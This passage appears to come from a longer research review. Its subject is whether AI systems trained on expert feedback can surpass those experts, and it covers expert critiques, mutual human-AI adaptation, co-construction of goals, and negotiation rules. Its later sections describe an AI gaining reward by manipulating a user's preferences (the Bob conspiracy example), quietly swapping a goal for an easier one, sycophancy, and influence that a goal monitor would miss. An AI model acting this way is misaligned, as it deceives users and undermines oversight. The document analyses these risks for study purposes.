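However, the expert knew more when reviewing than when shopping. While writing critiques, it had access to information that the students did not see, such as reference solutions and marking criteria. Similarly, a doctor who corrects an AI's X-ray reports with the biopsy results in front of her could make the AI better at reading X-rays than she is without those results, because her corrections would pass on what the biopsies had shown.

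When Zeng and colleagues withheld the extra information from the reviewer in the customer service tasks, the three smaller students scored 7.5 points lower on average. Their scores fell by only 2.7 points when the reviewer kept that information but got a minimal prompt instead of detailed instructions on what counts as a mistake. The extra information therefore helped more than the detailed instructions. The researchers made this comparison only for customer service, so it remains unclear whether the students would have surpassed the expert at shopping without the extra information.

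A more capable expert also helped in the other systems. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as SynAct's expert, the average gain on tasks where agents applied the rules fell from 8.8 to 4.9 points. In one rule, Sonnet recommended a mistake that the evidence showed agents should avoid, but the rule did no harm because it was never used.

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *EAPO*, withdrew the expert gradually. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and let it consult several copies of a larger model, QwQ-32B. At training step s, each reply from the expert had a 1/s chance of reaching the learner, so every reply got through at the first step but only about one in a hundred did at step 100. The learner took the final tests without access to the expert.

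The learner's average score on three sets of competition problems rose from 42.5 to 64.1 per cent. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning with an answer key, which raised the score to 59.2 without any expert. The expert added the remaining 4.9 points. The main comparison does not include QwQ-32B's own score, so it doesn't show whether the learner matched its teacher.

With a smaller expert, of 14 billion parameters, the learner averaged only 61.6. On one of the three tests, it scored slightly lower with this expert than with none, at 54.7 per cent against 55.1. That difference is too small to show that the weaker expert did harm, but it is what one would expect if an expert helps less as the learner approaches the expert's level. A learner with an answer key can also keep improving by itself after the expert can no longer help.

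### The same expert, different feedback

Zeng and colleagues also trained the smaller students to imitate the expert's own attempts. On shopping tasks, these students succeeded only 15 to 19 per cent of the time, less than before any training, although the expert succeeded 53 per cent of the time. They had learned to keep searching, as the expert did, but not when to stop and buy something. One round of critiques from the same expert brought the students to between 59 and 65 per cent. Researchers who had tried only demonstrations might have wrongly blamed the students or the expert rather than the kind of feedback.

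In customer service, however, demonstrations worked slightly better than critiques for the two Gemma students, and a mixture of both worked best. The critiques still contained information that the corrected steps lacked. Students trained only on the expert's explanation of a mistake did 5 points better on average than students trained only on the correction.

Song and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics. When they trained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate expert solutions, its average score fell from 42.5 to 35.3 per cent. A lighter form of the same training left the score about the same. But their comparison with EAPO is less direct, because EAPO's training also used the answer key.

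Feedback can also be too condensed. SynAct's expert, Claude, has to fit everything it learns into one short rule, so showing it more evidence may not help. Across six combinations of model and task, the average gain was 7.1 points when Claude saw the top tenth of the ranked decisions, 9.2 when it saw the top quarter and 6.8 when it saw half. The differences are small compared with the noise, but Liu and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: a rule covering many different mistakes becomes less focused. Another round would not necessarily fix this if Claude still had to fit everything into a few lines.

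### Small learners and easy tests

The same expert can help one learner much more than another. In SynAct's crafting game, Gemma-3-4B succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time without feedback and never more than 6.3 per cent with it. Qwen3-32B, which got its rules from the same Claude model, reached 67.2 per cent. Claude could evidently teach the game, so the smaller model's own ability was most likely the limit. But size alone does not predict how well a learner will end up doing. In Zeng and colleagues' shopping test, the smallest Gemma student finished ahead of Gemma 4 31B.

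A test can also make gains look smaller as scores approach 100 per cent. Yang and colleagues ran HILA on GSM8K with four different models:

| Model | Alone | With HILA | Points gained | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 45.3% | 83.9% | 38.6 | 70% |
| Llama 8B | 72.8% | 89.9% | 17.1 | 63% |
| Qwen 3B | 83.3% | 91.2% | 7.9 | 47% |
| Qwen 7B | 90.7% | 94.7% | 4.0 | 43% |

The weakest model gained almost ten times as many points from the expert as the strongest did. But the strongest had only 9.3 points left to gain, and HILA still removed 43 per cent of its errors. The Qwen models even had the stronger expert, GPT-4o, while the Llama models had GPT-4o-mini.

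Developers can avoid this mistake by also testing on harder problems. The system with the 8-billion-parameter Llama seemed to have little left to learn on GSM8K, but it still got almost two thirds of the AMC problems wrong.

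## A simulated test in which both partners adapt

In all of these experiments, the experts who corrected the agents did not change. In Li and Song's system, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), both partners change. A doctor who worked with an AI might learn to explain herself better, so that her corrections conveyed more of what she knows. She might also discover that her outdated rule was wrong. BiCA tests something like the first possibility, with a neural network in place of the doctor.

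### The navigation game

In the main experiment, an AI has to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 board where obstacles cover 20 to 30 per cent of the squares during training. It sees only a 3-by-3 patch from its own position, and can go forward, turn left or right, or stay where it is. The simulated human sees the whole board and guides the AI with short symbols, such as a compass direction, a number from one to four or a landmark. The AI can reply with requests and proposals.

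Each attempt lasts at most 80 steps. The pair earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, 5 per collision and 0.05 per symbol. A pair that got there in 20 steps, with one collision and 40 symbols, would score

50 − 20 − 5 − 2 = 23.

The simulated human chooses its symbols from a table that links situations to messages. Whenever it receives a message from the AI or a hint from a separate instructor network, it has a 10 per cent chance of updating the table. To imitate human error, Li and Song make it send a wrong symbol 5 per cent of the time and occasionally miscount.

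### What BiCA trains for

BiCA consists of five networks. Besides the AI and the simulated human, there is a protocol generator, which produces the codes behind the AI's messages, and a representation mapper, which translates the human network's internal state into the AI's terms. The fifth network is the instructor. They all train on a single loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. It has these parts:

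- Task reward: both partners become more likely to repeat actions that earned points.
- Limits on drift: each partner pays a penalty if its behaviour moves more than a set distance from where it started.
- Message complexity: the AI pays for messages that vary a lot, which favours a small, simple vocabulary.
- Internal representations: the pair pays when the two networks represent the situation differently.
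- Teaching: the pair pays whenever the instructor steps in, so it has a reason to manage without help.

In symbols, with simplified names for some of the terms, the loss is

L = L_task + λ_A [D_A − τ_A]₊ + λ_H [D_H − τ_H]₊ + β L_message + μ L_rep + κ L_teach.

D_A and D_H are the Kullback–Leibler divergences between each partner's current and starting behaviour, and τ_A and τ_H are the amounts of drift allowed. The brackets with a plus sign turn negative numbers into zero. With an allowance of 0.10, an AI that has drifted by 0.07 incurs no penalty, and one that has drifted by 0.13 incurs a penalty of λ_A × 0.03. The weights λ_A and λ_H each rise while the corresponding partner exceeds its allowance and fall when it is back within it, so the penalty for staying over the limit keeps growing. The developers tune the other three weights.

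L_message measures how much the AI's messages for a particular code differ from its messages overall. This penalty would be zero if the AI sent the same mix of messages for every code, but then its partner would learn nothing from them, so training has to balance the penalty against the points gained from useful messages. L_rep combines a distance between the networks' internal representations with a term that shrinks as the representations become more correlated. L_teach is the share of steps on which the instructor intervenes.

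The limit on human drift would be hard to apply to a real person. Developers can calculate and penalise a network's drift, but with a doctor they could only watch how her decisions changed and adjust the AI. Li and Song acknowledge that systems which actively shape human behaviour raise ethical questions that a technical limit can't settle.

### Results in points and in percentages

Li and Song compared BiCA with a one-way baseline, in which the simulated human's behaviour was fixed. They mostly report relative changes, which look larger than the differences in percentage points:

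| Measure | Baseline | BiCA | Difference | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70.3% | 85.5% | 15.2 points | +21.6% |
| Average steps | 59.7 | 53.8 | −5.9 steps | −9.9% |
| Bidirectional alignment score | 56.5% | 68.9% | 12.4 points | +21.9% |
| Cognitive complementarity score | 56.3% | 82.2% | 25.9 points | +46.0% |
| Mutual adaptation rate | 27.2% | 89.6% | 62.4 points | +230% |
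| Protocol convergence | 19.5% | 84.3% | 64.8 points | +332% |

The success rate is the most useful of these figures. BiCA reached the goal in about 15 more of every 100 attempts, a substantial gain.

The saving in steps adds little to this, because every failed attempt counts as 80 steps and BiCA failed less often. Without the failures, BiCA's average is

(53.8 − 0.145 × 80) / 0.855 ≈ 49 steps,

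and the same calculation gives about 51 for the baseline. Both are surprisingly slow. Two squares picked at random on an 8-by-8 board are only about five squares apart, so even the successful pairs usually took a very roundabout route.

Li and Song also claim that BiCA was 23 per cent more robust in conditions that differed from training, and that the messages it developed outperformed handcrafted ones by 84 per cent. They don't give the rates behind either figure, so the 23 per cent gain could be a rise from 60 to 74 per cent or from 10 to 12 per cent.

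The simulation also gives BiCA an advantage on robustness. When conditions change, the simulated human's rate of wrong symbols doubles to 10 per cent unless an instructor guides it, and the baseline has no instructor. At least part of BiCA's gain may therefore come from a rule that Li and Song wrote into the simulated human.

### Why the comparison does not isolate mutual adaptation

Li and Song's baseline lacks a human that adapts, but it also lacks the protocol generator, the representation mapper and the instructor. Removing any of these three could account for some or all of the 15 points. Without the protocol generator, for instance, the baseline's AI may have had no good way to signal what it needed to its partner. A fair test would have kept all five networks and frozen only the human one.

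Li and Song trained 15 variants of BiCA to see which parts mattered, but this variant was not among them. The 15 variants reached the goal in only 3 to 16 per cent of attempts, compared with 85.5 per cent for the unmodified system. It is hard to believe that every change, including giving the networks more capacity, would lower the success rate that much. The variants may have had less training, but Li and Song don't explain the gap or list the unmodified system alongside the variants.

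The paper describes testing each variant in five runs of 100 attempts, but the variants' overall success rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each rate comes from 32 attempts. If so, the best variants succeeded five times and the worst once, which is too little data to rank them.

Several of the other scores are Li and Song's own measures, and some are difficult to interpret. They give no formula for the mutual adaptation rate or protocol convergence. They also report a "teaching effectiveness" of 45.3 per cent for the baseline, although it had no instructor. The bidirectional alignment score is defined as the average of five components, but one of these is the match between internal representations, which BiCA trains to improve and the baseline does not. BiCA would have an advantage on that component even if its two partners cooperated no better than the baseline's.

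The claimed 46 per cent improvement in synergy is a relative rise in the complementarity score, which mixes synergy with a measure of how different the partners are. Li and Song don't separately report how the team compared with its better member, so the score could have risen without any synergy.

In a second experiment, the AI suggested where to look in a collection of computer-generated shapes, and simulated users picked the ones they liked. The correlation between the users' preferences and the AI's predictions of them was 0.59, but the experiment had no baseline for comparison.

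### Whether BiCA exceeds its expert

The navigation game does not test whether an AI can exceed an expert. The simulated human sees the whole board. Li and Song use a standard search program to make sure that a route to the goal exists, and the same program would find the shortest one. Anyone with the full map who could move the AI directly should therefore succeed nearly every time, so the 85.5 per cent success rate is below what the expert's knowledge allows.

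The first premise of the ceiling claim is also false here, because the AI in both systems doesn't learn from an expert's feedback in the sense the claim intends. Nobody rates or corrects the AI in either system, although Li and Song say the baseline follows the RLHF approach. The AI learns from the game's points, which an automatic check awards.

BiCA is more relevant to the feedback channel, one possible reason an AI stops improving. Its human partner starts with the necessary information and has to convey it in a few symbols. If adaptation by both sides really caused the gain, a doctor and an AI might also do better once they had worked out a good shorthand. But BiCA's human only learned to communicate and act better within the game. It had no false beliefs about the board to correct, so the result doesn't suggest that a doctor would give up her outdated rule.

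### Partners that understand only each other

Networks that train together may also develop habits that no one else shares. As a hypothetical example, one might learn to turn twice on the spot to mean "go north", and its partner might learn to read the signal. They would score well together, but either would do worse with a new partner. Li and Song don't report how BiCA's AI performed with a partner it had not trained with.

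*Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid such private conventions and tests it in a version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks on opposite sides of a counter have to make one of three salads, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side. The cooks can't talk, so each has to work out from the other's movements which salad to make.

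A fuller account, *NestRL* (2026), shows how bad the problem can be. When Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together in the usual way, the pairs succeeded in every attempt. When the researchers swapped the partners, the success rate fell to 18.75 per cent. Some of the new pairs failed because the partners chose different salads, but agents that had learned to make the same salad often failed together too.

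Nested training avoids this by training the agents one level at a time:

- Level 0: simple hand-written programs, each of which makes one salad and ignores its partner.
- Level 1: networks that train with the level-0 programs and learn to adapt to whichever one they meet. These stand in for people.
- Level 2: the AI itself, which trains with a group of level-1 networks.

At each level, the partners from the level below no longer change. The AI can't invent a private signal with a level-1 partner, because the partner isn't learning and won't come to understand it. But the AI still gets practice with partners that adapt, since level-1 partners respond to what it does during the game.

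Biswas and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, private conventions can't arise in this way. Let V_j be the AI's average score with partner j, and let V_j* be the best score anyone could get with that partner. Averaged over k partners,

(V_1 + … + V_k) / k ≤ (V_1* + … + V_k*) / k,

and the two sides are equal only if the AI does as well as possible with every partner. The proof assumes that some way of playing achieves this and that training finds it. By definition, a private convention fails with anyone who doesn't share it. The level-0 programs share none, so the level-1 networks that train with them can't learn any, and the same reasoning then applies to level 2.

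The proof follows almost directly from the definition and relies on the strong assumption that training finds the best possible way of playing. It also doesn't address whether level-1 networks behave like people. Most of the support for the method therefore has to come from the experiments.

### How well nested training worked

In the first report, the AI succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts with eight adaptive partners it had never encountered, compared with 57.5 per cent for the best alternative method. In a more informative comparison from the fuller study, Biswas and colleagues trained six designs for an adaptive agent, including their own, both with fixed partners only and with nested training. With new adaptive partners, the agents succeeded 35 to 63 per cent of the time after training with fixed partners only and 68 to 92 per cent of the time after nested training. Every design did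 better with nested training.

This comparison keeps the design the same and changes only the training partners, a control that the BiCA experiment lacks. The researchers' own design rose from 63 to 82 per cent, but another design rose from 35 to 92. The choice of training partners evidently mattered more than the details of the network.

Nested training helped because it taught the AI to commit to a salad first. Level-1 partners had learned to wait and see which salad the other cook was making. An agent trained only with fixed partners usually waited too, so both cooks could hesitate until time ran out. The AI with nested training committed to a salad before its partner in about 80 per cent of the attempts in which the pair plated one, and the partner generally followed.

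Taking the lead doesn't help if the partner can't follow. In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the AI had to find out which. It succeeded 77 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 41 per cent for agents with the usual training. It often picked up an ingredient and held it to see how its partner reacted. But it recovered poorly when its first choice was wrong. It switched to a suitable ingredient in 61 per cent of these cases, and only 21 per cent of those attempts succeeded after the switch.

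Biswas and colleagues also tried GPT-6.1, an OpenAI language model that had no practice with these partners. It had ready-made actions such as chopping, so it only had to decide what to do next. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time in the easier version, more often than the researchers' own agent, but only 33 per cent of the time in the harder one. In the harder version, its success rate rose from 16 per cent in its first attempt with a partner to 46 per cent in its fifth. So a capable general model may not need special training to lead a flexible partner, but may need it to discover what a less flexible partner can do.

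All of these partners were simulated, and the new ones came from the same training process as the familiar ones. Biswas and colleagues therefore had 25 people play with their new AI and with PACE, the strongest of the earlier methods. The pairs delivered 79.6 per cent of the salads with the new AI and 52.0 per cent with PACE. Players also rated the new AI as more adaptive, at 4.42 out of 7 against 2.56 for PACE. The new AI's results improved over five consecutive attempts with the same person and PACE's did not, but the study can't show how much of that improvement came from the AI adjusting to the player and how much from the player adjusting to the AI.

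This is better evidence for training with adaptive partners than BiCA provides, but it doesn't test the ceiling claim either. Under the game's rules, neither cook can make a salad alone, so each would score zero. There is therefore no unaided expert to surpass, and any success counts as synergy.

### How rarely researchers study mutual adaptation

Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works on how people and AI systems collaborate. Both partners adapted in only seven. Only the AI adapted in eight, only the human did in 12, and neither did in 23. One of the seven is a theoretical account of how whole populations and AI systems change each other, not an experiment.

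These counts don't measure how common mutual adaptation is across the field, and a different selection of papers could have given a different share. Moghaddam and Alipour wanted to cover every kind of mechanism, not every paper, and they stopped searching when new papers no longer added to their categories.

An earlier review is only weak evidence against them. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found two-way adaptation in 84 per cent of the papers they examined, but they had searched for such papers and set out to exclude those in which only the AI adapted, so a high share was inevitable. Their review does show that a literature on the subject exists. They began with 373 search results and ended with a table of 77 papers, many of them about robots that carry tables, wait on customers or help with rehabilitation. Several of the studies had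 ten participants or fewer. They also found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" inconsistently, which makes results harder to find and compare.

There is even less evidence on long-term effects. Li and Song's attempts end after 80 steps, and only 11 of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed followed people beyond a single episode. An expert would probably need much longer to unlearn a mistake she has made for years. She might also change for the worse. Moghaddam and Alipour warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinctive knowledge that made a person useful to the team. If a doctor came to agree with her AI about everything, it could easily predict her judgments, but she could no longer correct it.

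## Letting the AI negotiate the solution and the goal

In BiCA's navigation game and in the salad game, both partners adapted, but the rules fixed the goal. Experts often start with only a rough goal. A doctor designing a template for chest X-ray reports with an AI's help may not know whether every small shadow needs a measurement until she has seen a few drafts. The AI's suggestions may also help her decide.

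Some researchers therefore want the AI to have a say in what the right answer is or what the goal should be. An AI that can keep its answer when the expert wrongly rejects it doesn't have to learn her mistakes. But if it can change her goal, it can also replace it with an easier one.

### Working out a program and its goal together

In *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation*, Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) propose human–AI co-construction (HAI-Co2), a framework for complex expert work such as writing software or the related-work section of a scientific paper. They exclude games like chess, where the goal is clear from the start and a computer can check whether a player has reached it. They want the expert and the AI to be equal partners with different strengths. The expert may better understand what the people who need a program want from it, while the AI can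 search more information and make better use of tools such as compilers.

HAI-Co2 treats the work as a search through possible drafts at several levels of detail. For a program, the levels are a description in ordinary language, a diagram of how the parts fit together, and the code. Each program has one diagram, but many programs can fit the same diagram, so an expert can correct the plan before the AI has written any code.

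A utility function U_t(x) gives the quality of draft x at time t. Dutta and colleagues define quality as the expert perceives it, but the AI's suggestions can influence the function too, and it changes as the partners revise their goals. Neither partner knows the function exactly. The AI estimates it from the expert's choices, comments and edits, and looks for drafts that score well on the estimate. If the expert changes draft x into draft x′, for example, the AI can try to learn what she values from the difference

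U_t(x′) − U_t(x).

In older designs, such as the robot that learned to disobey mistaken orders, the person has a fixed goal from the start and the AI has to infer it. Dutta and colleagues instead think that in complex work the goal takes shape only as the work proceeds. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) also argues that preferences emerge through interaction, and that satisfying them is only part of alignment.

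Dutta and colleagues illustrate the framework with a user who asks for a Python program that simulates a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. GPT-4 Turbo, which does all of the AI's work in this example, writes two specifications, one with seven modules and one with five. The user picks the longer one, deletes the modules for utilities and for configuration and settings, and adds one for handling and logging errors. The model turns all this into five written rules, one of which is that the user prefers a detailed modular design. It then writes two new specifications that take the rules into account, and the user picks one.

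The model uses that specification to produce four diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software design. To save the user time, it compares the diagrams in pairs itself, using the specification and the five rules, and keeps two. It turns each into a Python program. The user says which program is better and can report errors or ask for new features, and the next round starts from there.

All five rules record only the user's preferences, so the example shows the user's goal becoming more precise rather than the two partners negotiating over it. The AI still has considerable influence, because it writes the specifications that the user chooses from and discards two of the four diagrams without asking.

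HAI-Co2 is still a proposal, and its performance has not been tested. The example leaves out several of its main parts, including a purpose-built utility function. Dutta and colleagues asked 14 doctoral students in language technology to compare a sample session with one in which a user worked with GPT-4 Turbo alone. Twelve found HAI-Co2 more suitable for developing software, and 11 thought it adapted better when the user's preferences changed. But the students judged how well each assistant followed and refined requests. Dutta and colleagues did not measure whether the programs simulated a pendulum correctly, or whether an expert could have written a better one without help, and they say they did not intend the comparison as a systematic evaluation.

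### Partial acceptance of X-ray reports

*Negotiative Alignment* (Doo, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for medicine in which clinicians refine an AI's output over several rounds. A clinician can accept the useful parts of a chest X-ray report, flag the errors and score how serious each one is.

Such scores carry more information than a verdict on the whole report. Suppose one draft misses a collapsed lung and another describes a normal heart too vaguely. A doctor who can only accept or reject might reject both, and the AI would learn nothing about which mistake matters more. If she gives the first error 10 points and the second 1 point, developers know which to work on. There is some evidence that a single verdict obscures differences in quality in practice. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), AI reports did about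 as well as radiologists' reports by the standard acceptability criterion, but fewer of them were good enough to use without revision.

Negotiative Alignment is at an even earlier stage than HAI-Co2. Doo and colleagues outline a proof of concept with a set of chest X-rays and MedRAX, a model that handles images and text, but present no finalized results. They write only that the scored errors "might guide future targeted model updates", and have not shown that training an AI on such scores improves it.

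It is also doubtful whether the AI negotiates at all. The published abstract refers to a "co-adaptive dialogue", but it describes actions only by the clinician, who refines, partly accepts, flags and scores. It mentions no step in which the AI defends a finding or the clinician has to answer an objection. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians who made decisions with AI advice on treating sepsis, also uses "negotiate" in its title for something that clinicians do.

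As described, Negotiative Alignment gives the AI more detailed feedback but doesn't correct the expert's own errors. It could even make them more harmful. If the doctor's outdated rule led her to mark a correct finding as a grave mistake, training on her scores would push the AI away from the truth more strongly than a plain rejection would.

An AI that could argue back might have stopped her, but it might also have talked her out of a correct judgement. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports both effects in chest imaging. When a language model gave better reasons, readers rejected fewer of its correct suggestions but accepted more of its wrong ones. Readers with more expertise were somewhat less likely to accept the wrong ones.

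### A rule for when to accept the other side's answer

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, give the AI a precise rule for when to defer to the person. They also make a version of the ceiling claim, that when an AI learns to imitate a person's labels, its understanding is "fundamentally bounded by the human's perspective". They want the AI to reach the conclusion that its evidence and the person's evidence support together.

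Their method is a naming game. Two players look at the same object but receive different information about it. Each has sorted the objects into private categories and has a current name for each object. One player proposes a name, drawn at random according to how likely that player thinks each name is. The other accepts it with probability

r = min(1, P(c | proposed name) / P(c | current name)),

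where c is the listener's own category for the object, and P(c | name) is the probability, in the listener's view, that something with that name belongs in that category. The listener therefore always accepts a name that fits its own evidence at least as well as the current one, and sometimes accepts a name that fits less well.

Suppose a doctor and an AI are deciding whether to call a shadow a tumour or a scar. The AI has only the image. It estimates that 60 per cent of tumours and 15 per cent of scars look like this shadow. If its current label is "tumour" and the doctor proposes "scar", it accepts with probability 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. If its current label is "scar" and she proposes "tumour", the ratio is 4, so r is 1 and the AI always accepts.

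The doctor has only the patient's history, which makes her 60 per cent sure that the shadow is a scar, so she proposes "scar" 60 per cent of the time and "tumour" 40 per cent of the time. An AI that currently says "tumour" then switches to "scar" with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 per proposal. An AI that says "scar" switches to "tumour" with probability 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Over many proposals, the share of the time in which the AI says "tumour" settles at

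0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15) ≈ 0.73.

Someone who had both the image and the history could have calculated this directly using Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence. They would multiply the doctor's belief in each name by how well the name fits the image, which gives 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.24 for a tumour and 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for a scar. Dividing 0.24 by the total, 0.33, again gives about 0.73. The game reaches the same answer without either side showing the other its evidence. An AI that accepted every proposal would say "tumour" only 40 per cent of the time, in line with the doctor's belief.

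The rule is named after the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a common way to sample from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The rule combines beliefs without checking whether they are true. If an outdated diagnostic rule made the doctor 95 per cent sure of a scar, the AI would say "tumour" only about 17 per cent of the time, even if she was wrong.

The calculation also treats the two sides' evidence as independent. If a doctor and an AI had learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, they would count the same evidence twice and become more confident in the mistake than either was before.

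### The naming game with people

Okumura and colleagues tested the rule in an online game about circles with a notch cut into them. Each participant saw ten circles in grey, which showed their lightness, size and notch direction. The computer received only numbers describing each circle's colour, including its lightness. The circles came from three overlapping groups, and neither side had enough information to sort them accurately alone. The participant and the computer proposed the names A, B and C to each other over 20 rounds, making 200 proposals in all.

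The researchers recruited 90 people and randomly assigned each to one of three computer partners. One partner followed the Metropolis–Hastings rule. Another accepted every name the person proposed, to represent an AI that only learns from a person. The third rejected every name, to represent an AI that only learns by itself. After excluding people who were inactive or did not follow the instructions, the researchers analysed 69 games.

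They scored the computer's names for agreement and accuracy. Agreement measures how closely its names in the last five rounds matched the names that both sides' evidence supported, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Accuracy measures how well its names matched the three true groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect sorting. The table gives averages, and its last column shows how accurately the people sorted the circles.

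| Computer partner | Games | Agreement | Accuracy of its names: start, end | Accuracy of the person's sorting: start, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings rule | 26 | 0.765 | 0.055, 0.609 | 0.438, 0.490 |
| Always accepts | 20 | 0.717 | −0.038, 0.469 | 0.394, 0.473 |
| Always rejects | 23 | 0.468 | −0.057, 0.404 | 0.344, 0.319 |

The computer using the Metropolis–Hastings rule did clearly better on agreement than the one that always rejected (p = 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰). Its lead in accuracy is less certain, because it was no longer significant when the researchers used a stricter correction for multiple comparisons.

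The computer that accepted everything is the more important comparison for the ceiling claim. Its average final accuracy was almost the same as that of the people who taught it (0.469 against 0.473), as the claim implies. The computer that could refuse ended with higher accuracy than its partners (0.609 against 0.490). But the difference between the two computers was not statistically significant for either agreement (p = 0.227) or accuracy (p = 0.173), and scores varied widely from game to game, so Okumura and colleagues do not claim that their rule performs better than accepting everything.

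The partner that accepted everything was also an imperfect stand-in for an AI that only learns from a person, because it still proposed names, and people could accept them and re-sort their circles. The names it learned from people may therefore have already reflected some of its own evidence, which would have made the two computers harder to tell apart.

The results also show signs of synergy. With the Metropolis–Hastings rule, the computer's names were more accurate than both the person's sorting and the computer's own private categories, which ended at 0.511. But the researchers do not report a test of these differences.

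People turned out to follow something like the rule without knowing it. The researchers estimated r for each name that a person had to accept or reject, and found that the chance of acceptance was roughly

0.645 × r + 0.201.

People accepted about 20 per cent of the names that the rule would always reject and about 85 per cent of those it would always accept, though individuals differed a lot. This is encouraging for the method, because the two sides combine their evidence properly only if both roughly follow the rule.

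In this game, however, the partners could disagree only about how to group and name what they saw. Okumura and colleagues say the experiment does not establish alignment of values or goals. A doctor and an AI with different goals for an X-ray report could not resolve that difference by pooling their evidence.

### How an AI could gain by changing what people want

HAI-Co2 does let the AI help to shape the goal, which carries a risk that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes the first batch and scores it −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later batch +100. Over three steps, an AI that always shows him conspiracy theories earns

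−100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

If leaving Bob alone earns 0, an AI that maximises the scores he gives at the time will earn more by changing him. But at the start, Bob would have wanted the AI never to change him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases in which a person can change from one state of mind to another but cannot change back. If the best average score is higher after the change than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, however low its score is at first. Shorter planning does not reliably remove the problem, because an AI that looks only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces trust later.

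Ordinary RLHF may create a similar incentive. Raters usually judge an answer after reading it, so if it has changed their minds, they judge it by the views it gave them. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring Bob's whole experience by the views he holds at the end, which would reward influencing him even if there were only one step.

Carroll and colleagues use these small invented examples to prove that such failures are possible, not to measure how common they are. In the hospital, such a failure might occur if the AI persuaded the doctor that a one-line summary was enough. She might then approve more of its reports, although her colleagues would learn less from them.

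Dutta and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a language model will replace a goal it has failed to reach with an easier one. They cite documentation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as evidence that this sometimes happens.

### A monitor and a last word for the user

Dutta and colleagues suggest two main safeguards but have built neither. One is a second AI that monitors the first and alerts the expert to any change in the goal that the first AI has not clearly communicated. The other is a rule that the user's preferences prevail if they conflict with the AI's. They also suggest training the AI on artificial examples of good conduct, such as announcing every change to the goal.

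The monitor would help against an AI that quietly dropped a requirement. In the pendulum example, it could detect if the module for logging errors disappeared from the specification without explanation. Dutta and colleagues add that the first AI must not be able to manipulate the monitor, but they do not explain how to ensure this.

Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss influence that happens openly. The AI could recommend one-line summaries to the doctor and argue for them until she agreed. It could also offer her only templates that are easy for it to fill in. She would choose one freely, the recorded goal would match her choice, and the monitor would flag nothing. To catch this, the monitor would have to consider which options the AI had left out.

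The rule that the user prevails has a similar gap, because it applies only when the user and the AI disagree. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he wants what the AI is showing him, so the rule no longer applies.

It is also unclear which of the user's preferences should prevail. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. If the AI should follow whatever she wants at the time, it has a reason to influence what she will want later.

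If only a person's first wishes count, they can't change their mind. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would keep him one, and would draw him back if he began to move away from those beliefs. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because he might repeat the preference the AI had maintained.

Holding people to their first wishes can also make them miserable. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An AI that served only his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

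Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve, and find that each either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of their own proposals lets the AI act only if the outcome is at least as good as doing nothing, judged from every state of mind the person could come to have. This protects Bob, but in his case it rules out every action the AI could take.

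A partial remedy for expert work is to record the goal first. The doctor could write down what she wants from the reports before she sees any of the AI's suggestions, and a colleague who had not worked with the AI could review later changes. This would make a gradual drift in her goal visible, though it would not show which goal was right.

### Whether the user's last word brings the ceiling back

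If the user wins every dispute, the AI can no longer be right when she is wrong, which again seems to limit it to her level. That depends on whether the dispute is about facts or about what someone wants.

Suppose the doctor and the AI answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a shadow is cancer. They agree on 80 and are right about 76 of those. On the other 20, one of them must be right, and it is the AI in 14 cases and the doctor in 6. Working alone, the AI would score 90 and the doctor 82. The final score depends on how they settle the 20 disputes:

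| Who or what settles the disputes | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The doctor | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| The AI | 76 + 14 = 90 |
| A biopsy or follow-up scan | 76 + 20 = 96 |

If the doctor has the last word on these questions, the final answers are exactly as accurate as hers alone, so her accuracy is again the limit. The same is true if the AI is sycophantic and gives in whenever she objects. An outside check gives the best result because it lets the doctor and the AI correct each other.

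Now suppose they disagree about how strong a suspicion should be before a report recommends a biopsy. This depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to do an unnecessary biopsy. If it is 19 times worse, and p is the probability of cancer, the report should recommend a biopsy when

19 × p > 1 − p,

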